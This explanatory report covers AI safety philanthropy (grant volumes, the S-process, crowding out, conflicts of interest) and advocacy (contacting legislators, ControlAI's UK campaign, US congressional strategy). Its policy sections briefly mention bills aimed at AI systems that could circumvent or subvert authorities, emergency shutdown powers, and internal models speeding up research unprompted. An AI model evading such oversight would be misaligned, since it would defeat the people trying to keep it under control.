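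Anthropic is now worth two-thirds more than Ransohoff assumed, but a pledge of $112 billion implies that the founders own about 9% of it, not 13%. The spending rate is more doubtful. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, pointed out in the same discussion that rich people have historically given away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, puts it at 1.2%, according to Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*. But $220 billion of the $370 billion already belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which Berger suspects will eventually have to pay out 5% a year, as private foundations do. If the foundation pays out 5% and everyone else gives 1.2%, the total is about $13 billion a year, roughly a third of the headline figure.

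Most of the money will go to other causes, such as medicine and poverty. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models the share that might reach AI safety. In its central case, the available money rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion. This is one person's scenario, built on many guesses. Hazell's forecast for 2026 is already higher than Chuzeville's $0.92 billion limit for 2028, so either the two figures cover different things, or the limit is too low, or some of the money is already going to weak projects.

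### Why it is hard to spend well

An organisation's room for more funding is how much more money it could use before the value of each extra dollar falls sharply. Ransohoff thinks too few good organisations have enough of it. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) replied that the United States already has 1.8 million nonprofits, which use about $600 billion a year. That is a good answer for food banks and clinics but a poor one for AI safety, where a 2025 count found only about 115 organisations.

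GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, and recipients need a mobile phone to receive it. To prepare for growth, it raised investment in 2026 for a supply chain that could provide many more phones. In AI safety, the shortage is more often of managers or people able to judge proposals.

Hazell guessed, after 20 minutes' work, that only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants full-time. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. While at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that looked good enough to fund rejected or delayed because nobody had time to examine them. He was encouraging readers to join his own profession, but his account of the delays is first-hand. Peter Favaloro, who assessed technical grants there when it was called Open Philanthropy, agreed that it had too few staff, but said that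 when his colleagues looked for the opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. More assessors would therefore help most if they also created projects, by finding founders or persuading applicants to try something more ambitious.

Funders also know little about how well their past grants worked. Hazell's best example is MATS, a research fellowship that got its first $250,000 in 2019 as a students' side project and now takes around 100 people at a time. He wrote that many of the other successes were too sensitive to describe. Successes that a funder picks out afterwards don't show how a typical grant turned out. A better check would be to choose 20 grants at random two years after payment, hire an outsider to compare what each recipient promised with what happened, and publish the results, including the failures.

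*The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* notes that American giving grew by $30 billion in the previous year, and argues that donors will spend the new billions whether or not they find good uses for them.

### A large funder's choices

A donor with a demanding job at an AI company and $50 million to give away can back existing groups, which can start quickly if they have managers to spare, or new founders, who can take on problems that nobody is working on. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for new founders.

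Tailwind pays in two stages, up to $2 million and then up to $20 million, which limits the cost of mistakes. If ten teams get $2 million each and three of them get $20 million more, the total is $80 million, including $14 million for the seven that received only the first payment. Paying all ten in full at the start would cost $220 million, including $154 million for those seven. But staged payments take time, and a new organisation may need most of 2027 just to hire people. A donor who thinks the next year matters most should put more into groups that already exist.

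Larger grants justify more investigation. If a review costs $5,000 in staff time and has a 10% chance of stopping a useless grant, it saves $2,000 on average on a $20,000 grant and $100,000 on a $1 million grant. It makes sense to let one trusted person approve the small grant. The large one warrants a proper review, though perhaps a fast one, like those Fast Grants did for COVID-19 research.

A busy donor also has to decide whose judgement to rely on. Reich has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, to spend everything in their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff. He thinks they can usually have only two of these, unless they hand their money to an organisation such as Coefficient Giving that gives on behalf of many donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as likely to be one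 of the two main channels for the new money, although Berger expects well under half of it to be given on Coefficient's advice.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if donors rely on one adviser, its mistakes are repeated across the whole field. He predicts that new donors will by default choose safe, well-known projects and miss small or unusual ones. He favours having many evaluators, and is one of the evaluators who earn a fee on the platform he recommends.

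### How the S-process works

That platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in summer 2026 with an expected first round of $15 million to $25 million in grants. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, helped develop the method it uses, the S-process, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype.

Each participant first estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each charity, given how much the charity already has. These estimates set a funding order. The participant's money goes to the best charity until the next dollar there would do no more good than a dollar to the second choice, and so on until the money runs out. Habryka's two rules for combining the orders are that people fund what they value most and that, when several want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away.

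Suppose Priya has $600,000 and Tom has $300,000, and they are considering a testing lab, a training course and a legal clinic.

- Priya would give the lab up to $450,000, then the course up to $300,000.
- Tom would give the lab up to $300,000, then the clinic up to $250,000.

Both want the lab to have its first $300,000. Priya's budget is twice Tom's, so she pays $200,000 of this and he pays $100,000. Only Priya wants the lab to have the next $150,000, so she pays it alone. She has $250,000 left for the course, and he has $200,000 left for the clinic.

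| | Lab | Course | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya pays | $350,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Tom pays | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total | $450,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Total if neither knew the other's plans | $750,000 | $150,000 | $0 |

Without coordination the lab would have received $300,000 more than even Priya thought it could use well, and the clinic would have received nothing.

Tom could cheat by hiding his interest in the lab. Priya would then pay for all of it, and he could give the clinic the full $250,000. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the process, but thinks the others would notice.

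Donors can also list evaluators instead of charities in their funding order and let those evaluators' choices direct the money. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) suggests that a round takes two or three hours for a donor who brings an evaluator they already trust, about ten for one who has to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 for one who picks the charities personally. For urgent projects that can't wait for the quarterly round, a donor can give a trusted person a budget to spend immediately. If that person pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round refills the budget, so people whose choices the evaluators later reject run out of money.

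The platform charges donors a fee of 5% on top of each grant, and 2% of the grant goes to the evaluator, or $20,000 on a $1 million grant. An evaluator who advises a donor to give less, or to wait, earns less, so donors have reason to be slightly wary of an evaluator's enthusiasm.

The older fund shows how the method can break down. In its 2026 round, recommenders were expected to review more than 200 applications in 30 hours, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt the process was failing. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know.

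The S-process favours projects that at least one person is excited about, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains. This helps unusual ideas, but it also lets through more bad ones. If six evaluators each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly liking a harmful project, there is a 47% chance that at least one will recommend it. In Lightcone Commons, nobody can block another person's grant. Donors should therefore ask separately whether a project could do damage, for example by publishing a dangerous method, and take one well-argued warning seriously even if the evaluator they follow is keen on the project.

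### When one gift replaces another

A grant can also achieve less than its size suggests when it displaces gifts the charity would otherwise have received, an effect called crowding out. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, followed more than 8,000 American charities and found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of its value. Most of the fall occurred because the charities did less fundraising once they had the grant.

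If c is the share of a grant that displaces other giving, then

money added = grant × (1 − c)

So if 60% of a $1 million grant displaces other giving, it adds $400,000. Measured values of c vary a lot, as Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, shows:

| Study | Share displaced | What $1 million adds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier American study by Payne | About 50% | About $500,000 |
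| More than 8,000 American charities | About 75% | About $250,000 |
| More than 13,000 Canadian charities | Close to 100% | Almost nothing |
| British charities applying for lottery money | No sign of full displacement; other income may have risen | Possibly more than $1 million |

The British study compared charities that won a grant with charities that had similar panel scores but did not win one. Charities with incomes below £1 million gained the most, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award. Most applicants wanted to add a distinct new activity. Winning may have shown other donors that the charity was good.

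All these studies are about public money and ordinary charities. AI safety groups depend on a handful of foundations and few hold fundraising events, so a new donor is more likely to displace another foundation's money than donations from the public. That foundation may then fund something else in AI safety. If the displaced $600,000 goes to work half as valuable, the original $1 million does as much good as $700,000 would with no displacement.

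Before making a large grant, a donor can ask the charity who else it will approach for money and what it will do if they all agree to give. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges of this kind, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. But a match adds nothing if the people who respond to it would have given anyway, and Lightcone Commons gives matching requests no special treatment.

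### What small donors can still do

Besides the candidates and partisan groups that Astral Codex Ten mentioned, small donors can support charities whose views large funders don't welcome. Hazell says a funder's firm preferences sometimes stop its staff from supporting work they think is good.

Individual donors can also fund very small projects. A grantmaker responsible for $20 million can't spend a day on a request for $3,000 to cover a student's travel or a month of someone's rent, but a friend or former colleague who knows the person's work can decide in an evening. Donors may overrate people they like, so it helps to ask for a short written plan and a report at the end.

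Small gifts can also protect a charity's independence. If 1,000 people each give $200 a year, the charity has $200,000 that no single donor can take away.

Donors don't need to investigate every gift thoroughly. Mowshowitz advises people to match their research to the size of the gift, and not to let it stop them from giving. He says he had no time to examine all the promising charities on his list, so a recommendation there is a good starting point but doesn't mean he has investigated the charity thoroughly.

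### Giving now or later

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money will soon reach the charities a donor cares about, the donor's own dollars are worth more before it arrives (reported in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Suppose a donor invests $10,000 for a year at 7% and ends with $10,700. If new donors have meanwhile halved the value of an extra dollar, that $10,700 does as much good as $5,350 would have done at the start. At 7%, waiting is better only if that value falls by less than about 6.5%.

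That favours giving before spring 2027, particularly to groups that Anthropic's staff are likely to support. The case for giving early is weaker for charities the staff will probably avoid, and it doesn't justify funding a project the donor doesn't yet understand.

The OpenAI Foundation faces the same question on a much larger scale. One participant in the discussion under *$1 billion is not enough* asked whether charities would prefer $100 now or $10,000 in six years. OpenAI's value would have to grow a hundredfold, from $850 billion to $85 trillion, for the Foundation's shares to produce that return. If OpenAI became that valuable, very powerful AI would probably have arrived already, and it would be too late for much of the safety work the money could have funded.

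Many of the new donors will use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor a tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. Reich calls these funds a scandal because American law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Berger is less worried, because on average they pay out around 20% a year. Reich replies that the average can be that high even if some accounts pay nothing for decades. A donor can avoid the problem by writing down a date for emptying the account and a charity to receive whatever remains. Reich suggests GiveDirectly for people who can't decide. It would also suit a donor who comes to think the alarm about AI is overstated.

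### Depending on the companies

Coefficient Giving has supported Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. This led Stan to worry more broadly that, as fortunes made in AI replace older ones, independent checking of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and said they would have guessed higher. There is little evidence for either estimate, but a charity can still work out how such a fall would affect it. A charity that gets 75% of its income from people whose wealth is in AI shares would lose 60% of its income if their giving fell by 80% along with the shares.

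Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, since money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled. This is true if the technology has hit a limit. But share prices can also collapse because a rival has overtaken Anthropic or a government has shut a company down, and the danger might then be as great as before.

Funders differ in how exposed they are to AI. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated their stake in Anthropic at $500 million, compared with more than $20 billion in his personal fortune and their foundation. The stake will have grown since, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, is spending heavily on AI.

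Charities have suddenly lost funding like this before. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading donor to effective altruist causes through the Future Fund. FTX collapsed in 2022, and he was later sentenced to 25 years for fraud. Groups that had relied on promised grants did not get them, and others faced demands to return money they had already received. Kaufman thinks such demands are unlikely with donations from Anthropic staff, because they earned their shares legitimately. But promised grants could easily fall through again, so a charity should hire people only with money it already has, and sell donated AI shares soon after they arrive.

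### Conflicts of interest

Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. They can't profit personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Shapira (2026) reports in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Yet the fund supports work on speed limits for training AI and on global off switches, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. A financial stake is a reason to look at a donor's record, and in this case the record is fairly reassuring.

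The problem is more serious for groups that evaluate AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no shares could still fear that a harsh report would upset its donors.

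Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone doesn't prove this, since funders turn down many groups for many reasons. Coefficient could answer the charge better by publishing how much it gives to groups that want AI development stopped and how it judged those it rejected. (Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.)

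The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest case, because it appoints the board of the company whose shares it holds. When nonprofit health insurers in California became businesses in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate governance. A critic quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* complains that OpenAI abandoned that model. Full separation would have a drawback, because control of the company could help the foundation make OpenAI safer. But groups that investigate OpenAI should get most of their money elsewhere.

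### Protecting good work from bad years

A charity and its donors can agree on most of these protections before the first payment:

1. **Reserves.** The charity keeps six to twelve months of costs in cash. This money does no work in the meantime, so a donor who expects the next year to be decisive may reasonably prefer six.
2. **A limit on any one source.** People with large holdings in the same AI company count as one donor, since a fall in its shares would affect them all. Groups that evaluate the company need the lowest limit.
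3. **Payment in advance.** Two years' money paid now is safer than a three-year promise from someone whose wealth is in AI shares.
4. **Publication.** An evaluator names its large donors and their stakes in AI companies, and no donor can see or change a report before the public does.
5. **Exit grants.** A funder that decides to stop gives notice and makes a final grant, so that the charity has time to find other support.

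A foundation that has been giving a group $1 million a year could end its support simply, by paying $600,000 the next year and $300,000 the year after. It could also tell other funders frankly whether it is leaving because the work was poor or because its own priorities have changed. A funder leaving a whole field can do more. *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups*, a hostile Fox News article, reports that when Open Philanthropy ended its criminal justice programme in 2021, it moved the work to a separate organisation called Just Impact, so groups that had relied on the programme still had somewhere to apply.

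## Influencing law and policy

People with no money to give can still contact the politicians who represent them. 80,000 Hours recommends this to anyone who can't change jobs. It says over 90% of US congressional staff think a visit or personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports this figure from a 2015 survey of about 190 staff.

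| Approach | Staff who thought it would have "some" or "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 94% |
| Personal email | 92% |
| Phone call | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 83% |
| Form email | 56% |

These numbers probably overstate constituents' influence. Staff have an obvious reason to say their office listens to voters, and "some" influence may be very little. A trade body for people who run associations helped pay for the report, and associations organise many letter-writing campaigns. Fitch and colleagues accept that many other factors matter in the few high-profile decisions that affect a politician's future.

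### Do messages change votes?

Two field experiments are more informative. In the first, published by Daniel Bergan in 2009, randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators received emails supporting a bill. An average of three emails per legislator raised support by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of the evidence. The size of the effect is less surprising given that each legislator represented only about 3,000 people.

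For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) worked with campaigners for a Michigan bill that would require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 over two weeks. A consulting firm rang voters, described the bill and offered to put them through to their legislator. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none. Bergan (2015) notes in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that tripling the number of calls made no detectable difference.

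The survey and the experiments measured different things, since a politician can give a constituent's visit some weight and still vote as they would have anyway. In Michigan, roughly one in eight of the targeted legislators voted differently because of the calls. The settings also differed, as the survey was about Congress, where members were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, and both experiments were in state legislatures.

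Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are in the news and divide the parties. AI is now constantly in the news, so a general plea to "do something about AI" may achieve little. But an amendment on how companies report AI incidents can be as obscure as the Michigan bill, and a few calls about it could matter.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the experiments to estimate how many personal messages it would take, on average, to change the result of one vote. The median estimates are 17,000 in a state like Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. With the writers' time counted as a cost, the totals are about $440,000 in Michigan, $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress. The range for Congress runs from $4 million to $500 million, and all the estimates are based on two experiments with one bill each. Still, the comparison suggests that someone with one free evening should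 write to their state legislator first if a relevant state bill is close to a vote.

### What to put in a message

Members of Congress want a constituent to answer four questions, according to Fitch and colleagues:

1. What do you want me to do?
2. Why?
3. How would it affect this area?
4. What is your personal connection to it?

Few messages describe local effects or include personal stories. In the Congressional Management Foundation's summary of the same research, 91% of congressional staff said information about local effects would be helpful, but only 9% received it frequently. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%.

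A nurse whose hospital lost its records system to a cyberattack could write to her representative, describe what happened on her ward, and ask for support for a named bill that would make AI companies report serious incidents. She should include her address to show that she is a constituent, and ask for a reply. Someone whose main fear is human extinction should say so, or the office may file the letter with complaints about data centres.

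Form letters count for less because they take almost no effort. In the 2015 survey, 47% of staff believed that constituents hadn't known about or approved most of the identical messages sent in their names. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'* says that a large number of emails stopped being a sign that many voters cared once emails became easy to send. AI worsens the problem because it can produce thousands of letters that look personal. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to write their own letters, and expects calls and visits to stand out more as AI-written messages become more common.

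A form letter may still be better than nothing. *Writing Your Representatives* suggests that most of the New Hampshire emails were probably form letters, though that was before AI could write them.

### Turning research into policy

Researchers can offer legislators more than a constituent's opinion, but their findings have to be turned into specific provisions before legislators can vote on them. If a paper concludes that AI companies should report dangerous incidents, a bill has to specify which companies must report, what counts as an incident, how soon they must report it, to whom, and what happens if they don't. Legislative staff will also ask which department would run the scheme and what it would cost.

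In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two bills introduced in Congress in summer 2026. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and require them to say whether it involved a model used inside the company. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover, among other things, an internal model that had substantially sped up AI research without anyone prompting it to. A researcher who measures how much AI speeds up research could help write that definition, for example by suggesting a test and a threshold.

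A draft bill doesn't need to be perfect, because Congress has its own lawyers to tidy the wording. American charities can do only limited lobbying, but they may publish research that favours a policy if it gives readers enough facts to judge for themselves.

Briefing politicians well is harder than the survey implies. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no sign that the lobbyists' information won support. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person, and a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave others the same information. The staffer raised support by about 4 points, while the campaigner did not raise it.

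One campaigner and one staff member provide little evidence for a general rule, and the other three experiments relied mainly on emails. Camp and colleagues also did not test relationships that take years to build, which lobbyists consider the most valuable part of their work. But the result is a good reason to take research to committee staff and legislative research services as well as to politicians, and to disclose who paid for it.

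Consultations and inquiries give outsiders a formal way to influence policy. On 18 November 2026 a committee of British MPs published *Guardrails for growth*, which drew on witnesses and written evidence. It recommended an AI safety and security bill, and a regulator that could pause risky training or block a model's release. Former AI company employees had told the committee about commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government doesn't have to accept any of the recommendations. The most useful submissions answer the question the officials asked, identify the rule that would fail, and offer replacement wording.

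Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests three approaches: make a better case for AI safety, find policies that also serve the government's existing goals, or prepare proposals for the next policy window. For a government that cares mainly about growth, she suggests using AI to develop vaccines faster, which would also help against engineered diseases. She insists that the benefit to the government's own goals must be genuine. An official who discovers that a "growth" policy was really about something else will be less willing to listen next time.

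### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, had no parliamentary contacts when it began approaching British politicians in late 2024. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures on its campaign statement, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and disclose this conflict of interest.

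About three full-time staff worked on this for 16 months, or roughly four person-years, with help from the rest of a team of 9 to 15. If a person-year costs £80,000, those four person-years cost about £2,600 a signature. Staff held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which produced only an estimated five to ten signatures.

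lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and places it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. But signatures aren't all worth the same. ControlAI's statement notes that experts have warned of extinction, says superintelligence would compromise security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign that without opposing party policy. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is a more demanding comparison, because it ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

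ControlAI has also influenced what Parliament discusses. Its work led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs supported it, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without its support.

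The bill also shows how hard drafting can be. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A developer might not know whether a system met that definition until after building it. The bill's effect would therefore depend largely on how the government used its separate power to restrict "precursors", the inputs that could contribute to such a system.

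Government policy did change that autumn. In October the AI minister announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how the same cybersecurity bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Burnham later set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his four proposed guardrails, which include human control and independent checks but no ban.

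ControlAI may have contributed to Andy Burnham's concern about AI, but there is stronger evidence for other causes. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. In future, ControlAI could measure its effect better by choosing at random which MPs to brief first, then comparing how often the briefed MPs and those still waiting asked ministers about AI over the next few months.

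### What Congress can pass in 2027

The Democrats will have at least 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 250 of the 435 House seats, according to Wiblin. Their House majority is enough to pass most bills there, but in the Senate, opponents can keep debate going indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need at most four Republican votes to reach 60. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, already want Congress to act on AI, so Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably possible.

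President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that any bill strong enough to slow the AI race could get that many votes now. But measures to protect AI models from theft by China, or to stop chip smuggling, might.

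Other routes don't depend on an override:

| Route | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill | Money for CAISSI, the federal body that tests AI models | Opponents can add their own clauses |
| Congressional hearings | Answers under oath about unreleased models and unpublished safety tests | They put no new safety duties on companies |
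| Senate votes on senior officials | Blocking nominees whose views on AI most senators reject | The president chooses the next nominee too |
| State laws, especially in California | Binding rules without the president's signature | Congress could override them |

Funding CAISSI would be a modest request. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Vetoing a whole defence bill over a sum like that would be politically damaging for Trump. Campaigners who use must-pass bills should also read what others add to them. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to stop states regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

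Wiblin thinks these routes could achieve a lot but not enough, and wants California to fill the gap until Congress can. That makes the future of state laws more important, and the movement has already fought over it.

### The Great American AI Act

Earlier in 2026, House members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded the federal testing body. In exchange, the AI industry would have gained pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override many state laws on AI development.

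Leading AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran ads against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads focused on pre-emption and never mentioned what the draft would do for safety. One showed images of a candlelight vigil for dead children as it appealed to viewers.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and liked the draft, sees two reasons for the groups' decision. They believed that public concern was growing and that they would get a better deal later. They had also joined child-safety groups, unions and populists in defending state laws, and most of those allies would never accept pre-emption in exchange for rules on frontier AI. He considers both reasons defensible, but objects that nearly the whole movement has bet on the same strategy. A politician who cares about AI safety but would accept a different compromise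 therefore has no group to turn to for support and can expect hostile advertisements.

Whether to hold out depends on what each outcome is worth. Suppose the draft would have been worth 60, the existing state laws are worth 40, and a better federal law would be worth 100. If p is the chance of getting the better law, waiting is the right choice when

100p + 40(1 − p) > 60

which is true if p is above one-third. But if the better law would come too late to do all its good, and were worth only 70, p would have to be above two-thirds. People who expect dangerous AI within a year or two should therefore be more willing to compromise now, unless they think the states will act faster than Congress.

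Events since then partly support the groups. The Hugging Face breach and the election both strengthened their position, and Leicht himself thinks the draft was probably never going to pass. But Trump still has his veto, and pre-emption may be one of the few things that could persuade him to sign a serious safety law. The groups would find it hard to offer pre-emption later after rejecting it so forcefully.

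Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of organisations, including some that can work with Republicans. One group could then negotiate while another held out. But a company or politician could find one agreeable group to endorse a weak bill and claim that the safety movement supported it. A new group can reduce this risk by publishing in advance the minimum it would accept in return for pre-emption, such as outside testing and penalties large enough to deter violations.

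### Campaign money

In the midterms, Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, spent about $3.7 million for each of its 17 candidates. Its industry-funded rival, Leading the Future, spent about $1.1 million for each of its 48. Leading the Future won 41 of its races, a larger share than Public First, but safe seats could explain the difference. If 38 of its candidates had been certain to win anyway, it would have won only three of the ten races in doubt.

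Employees of AI companies sometimes fund candidates their leaders oppose. In New York, the congressional candidate Alex Bores supported states' right to regulate AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted him to lose. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him.

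Donations may affect politicians in ways that election results don't show. In a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman, people who described themselves as donors got meetings with congressional offices more readily than people who described themselves as constituents. A meeting gives donors a chance to make their argument, though it doesn't guarantee a vote. Heavy spending can also backfire. Leicht says it has led some candidates to stop talking about AI, which would be a poor result for donors who want Congress to act.

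An American donor should find out whether a race is close, what the candidate has said about AI, and whether the money will go to the campaign or to an outside group. Campaigns must publicly name anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, which could matter to a donor who hopes to work for an administration of the other party.

### Guarding against harmful rules

A campaign can win and still leave the public worse off. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, isn't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Fist and colleagues, who wrote its recommendations, would support a policy now only if it passes five tests:

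1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research.
4. It doesn't systematically put more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

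A ban on all new data centres fails the first two tests, because most of what data centres do isn't dangerous. A voluntary promise to slow down fails the fourth, since it disadvantages only the companies that keep it. Incident reporting does well on all five if the definition of an incident is narrow.

The British shutdown amendment is a harder case. Data centres would have to install equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, which would cost money even if no emergency came. A minister could also misuse the power to turn off a company's computers. The amendment lets operators challenge a shutdown in the High Court, which helps with the fifth test but could slow the response to a real emergency.

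The tests are themselves biased, because they check whether people would regret a policy if the danger turned out to be small, but not whether the policy would be enough if the danger were large. Someone who agrees with Wiblin that the present options won't prevent a disaster could back a policy that passes all five tests and still fails to prevent one.

As a partial answer, Fist and colleagues propose defining in advance how much automation of AI research would be too dangerous. If a company exceeded that limit, the government would push it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Legislators who disagree about the danger could all vote for such a law, since the sceptics would expect it never to be triggered. The law would work only if someone outside the companies could tell when one had exceeded the limit,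 and the American body best placed to do that has a budget of $10 million a year.

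## Speaking in public and organising

Few people can draft a bill or brief a committee, but almost anyone can talk to the people around them. In late November, 80,000 Hours (2026) published Rob Wiblin's list of seven projects for people who worry about AI but can't change jobs. He thinks that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more careful AI development, and that governments would act if voters cared about it more. He advises readers to pick one project and start this week.

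### Which steps have evidence behind them

Wiblin's projects include talking to friends and colleagues, posting on social media, contacting elected representatives and correcting false ideas about AI. Astral Codex Ten, in a similar list, adds joining a campaign group. The evidence for these steps ranges from fairly good to almost none:

| Step | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
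| Contacting a representative | Field experiments in two state legislatures | Effects are probably smaller in Congress |
| Talking to people who trust you | Studies of voters since the 1940s | They weren't about AI |
| Correcting false claims | Experiments on fact-checking | People may accept the correction and keep their opinion |
| Joining a campaign group | Histories of successful campaigns | Failed campaigns get less study |
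| Posting opinions | Mostly Wiblin's own impressions | Nobody has measured the effect |

According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), early research on American elections found that conversations with respected people in a community were the main influence on how people voted. Wiblin suggests telling people how your thinking has changed, and sending good material to those who are becoming worried. A conversation also lets the other person ask questions and object, so the speaker finds out which parts of the argument are weak.

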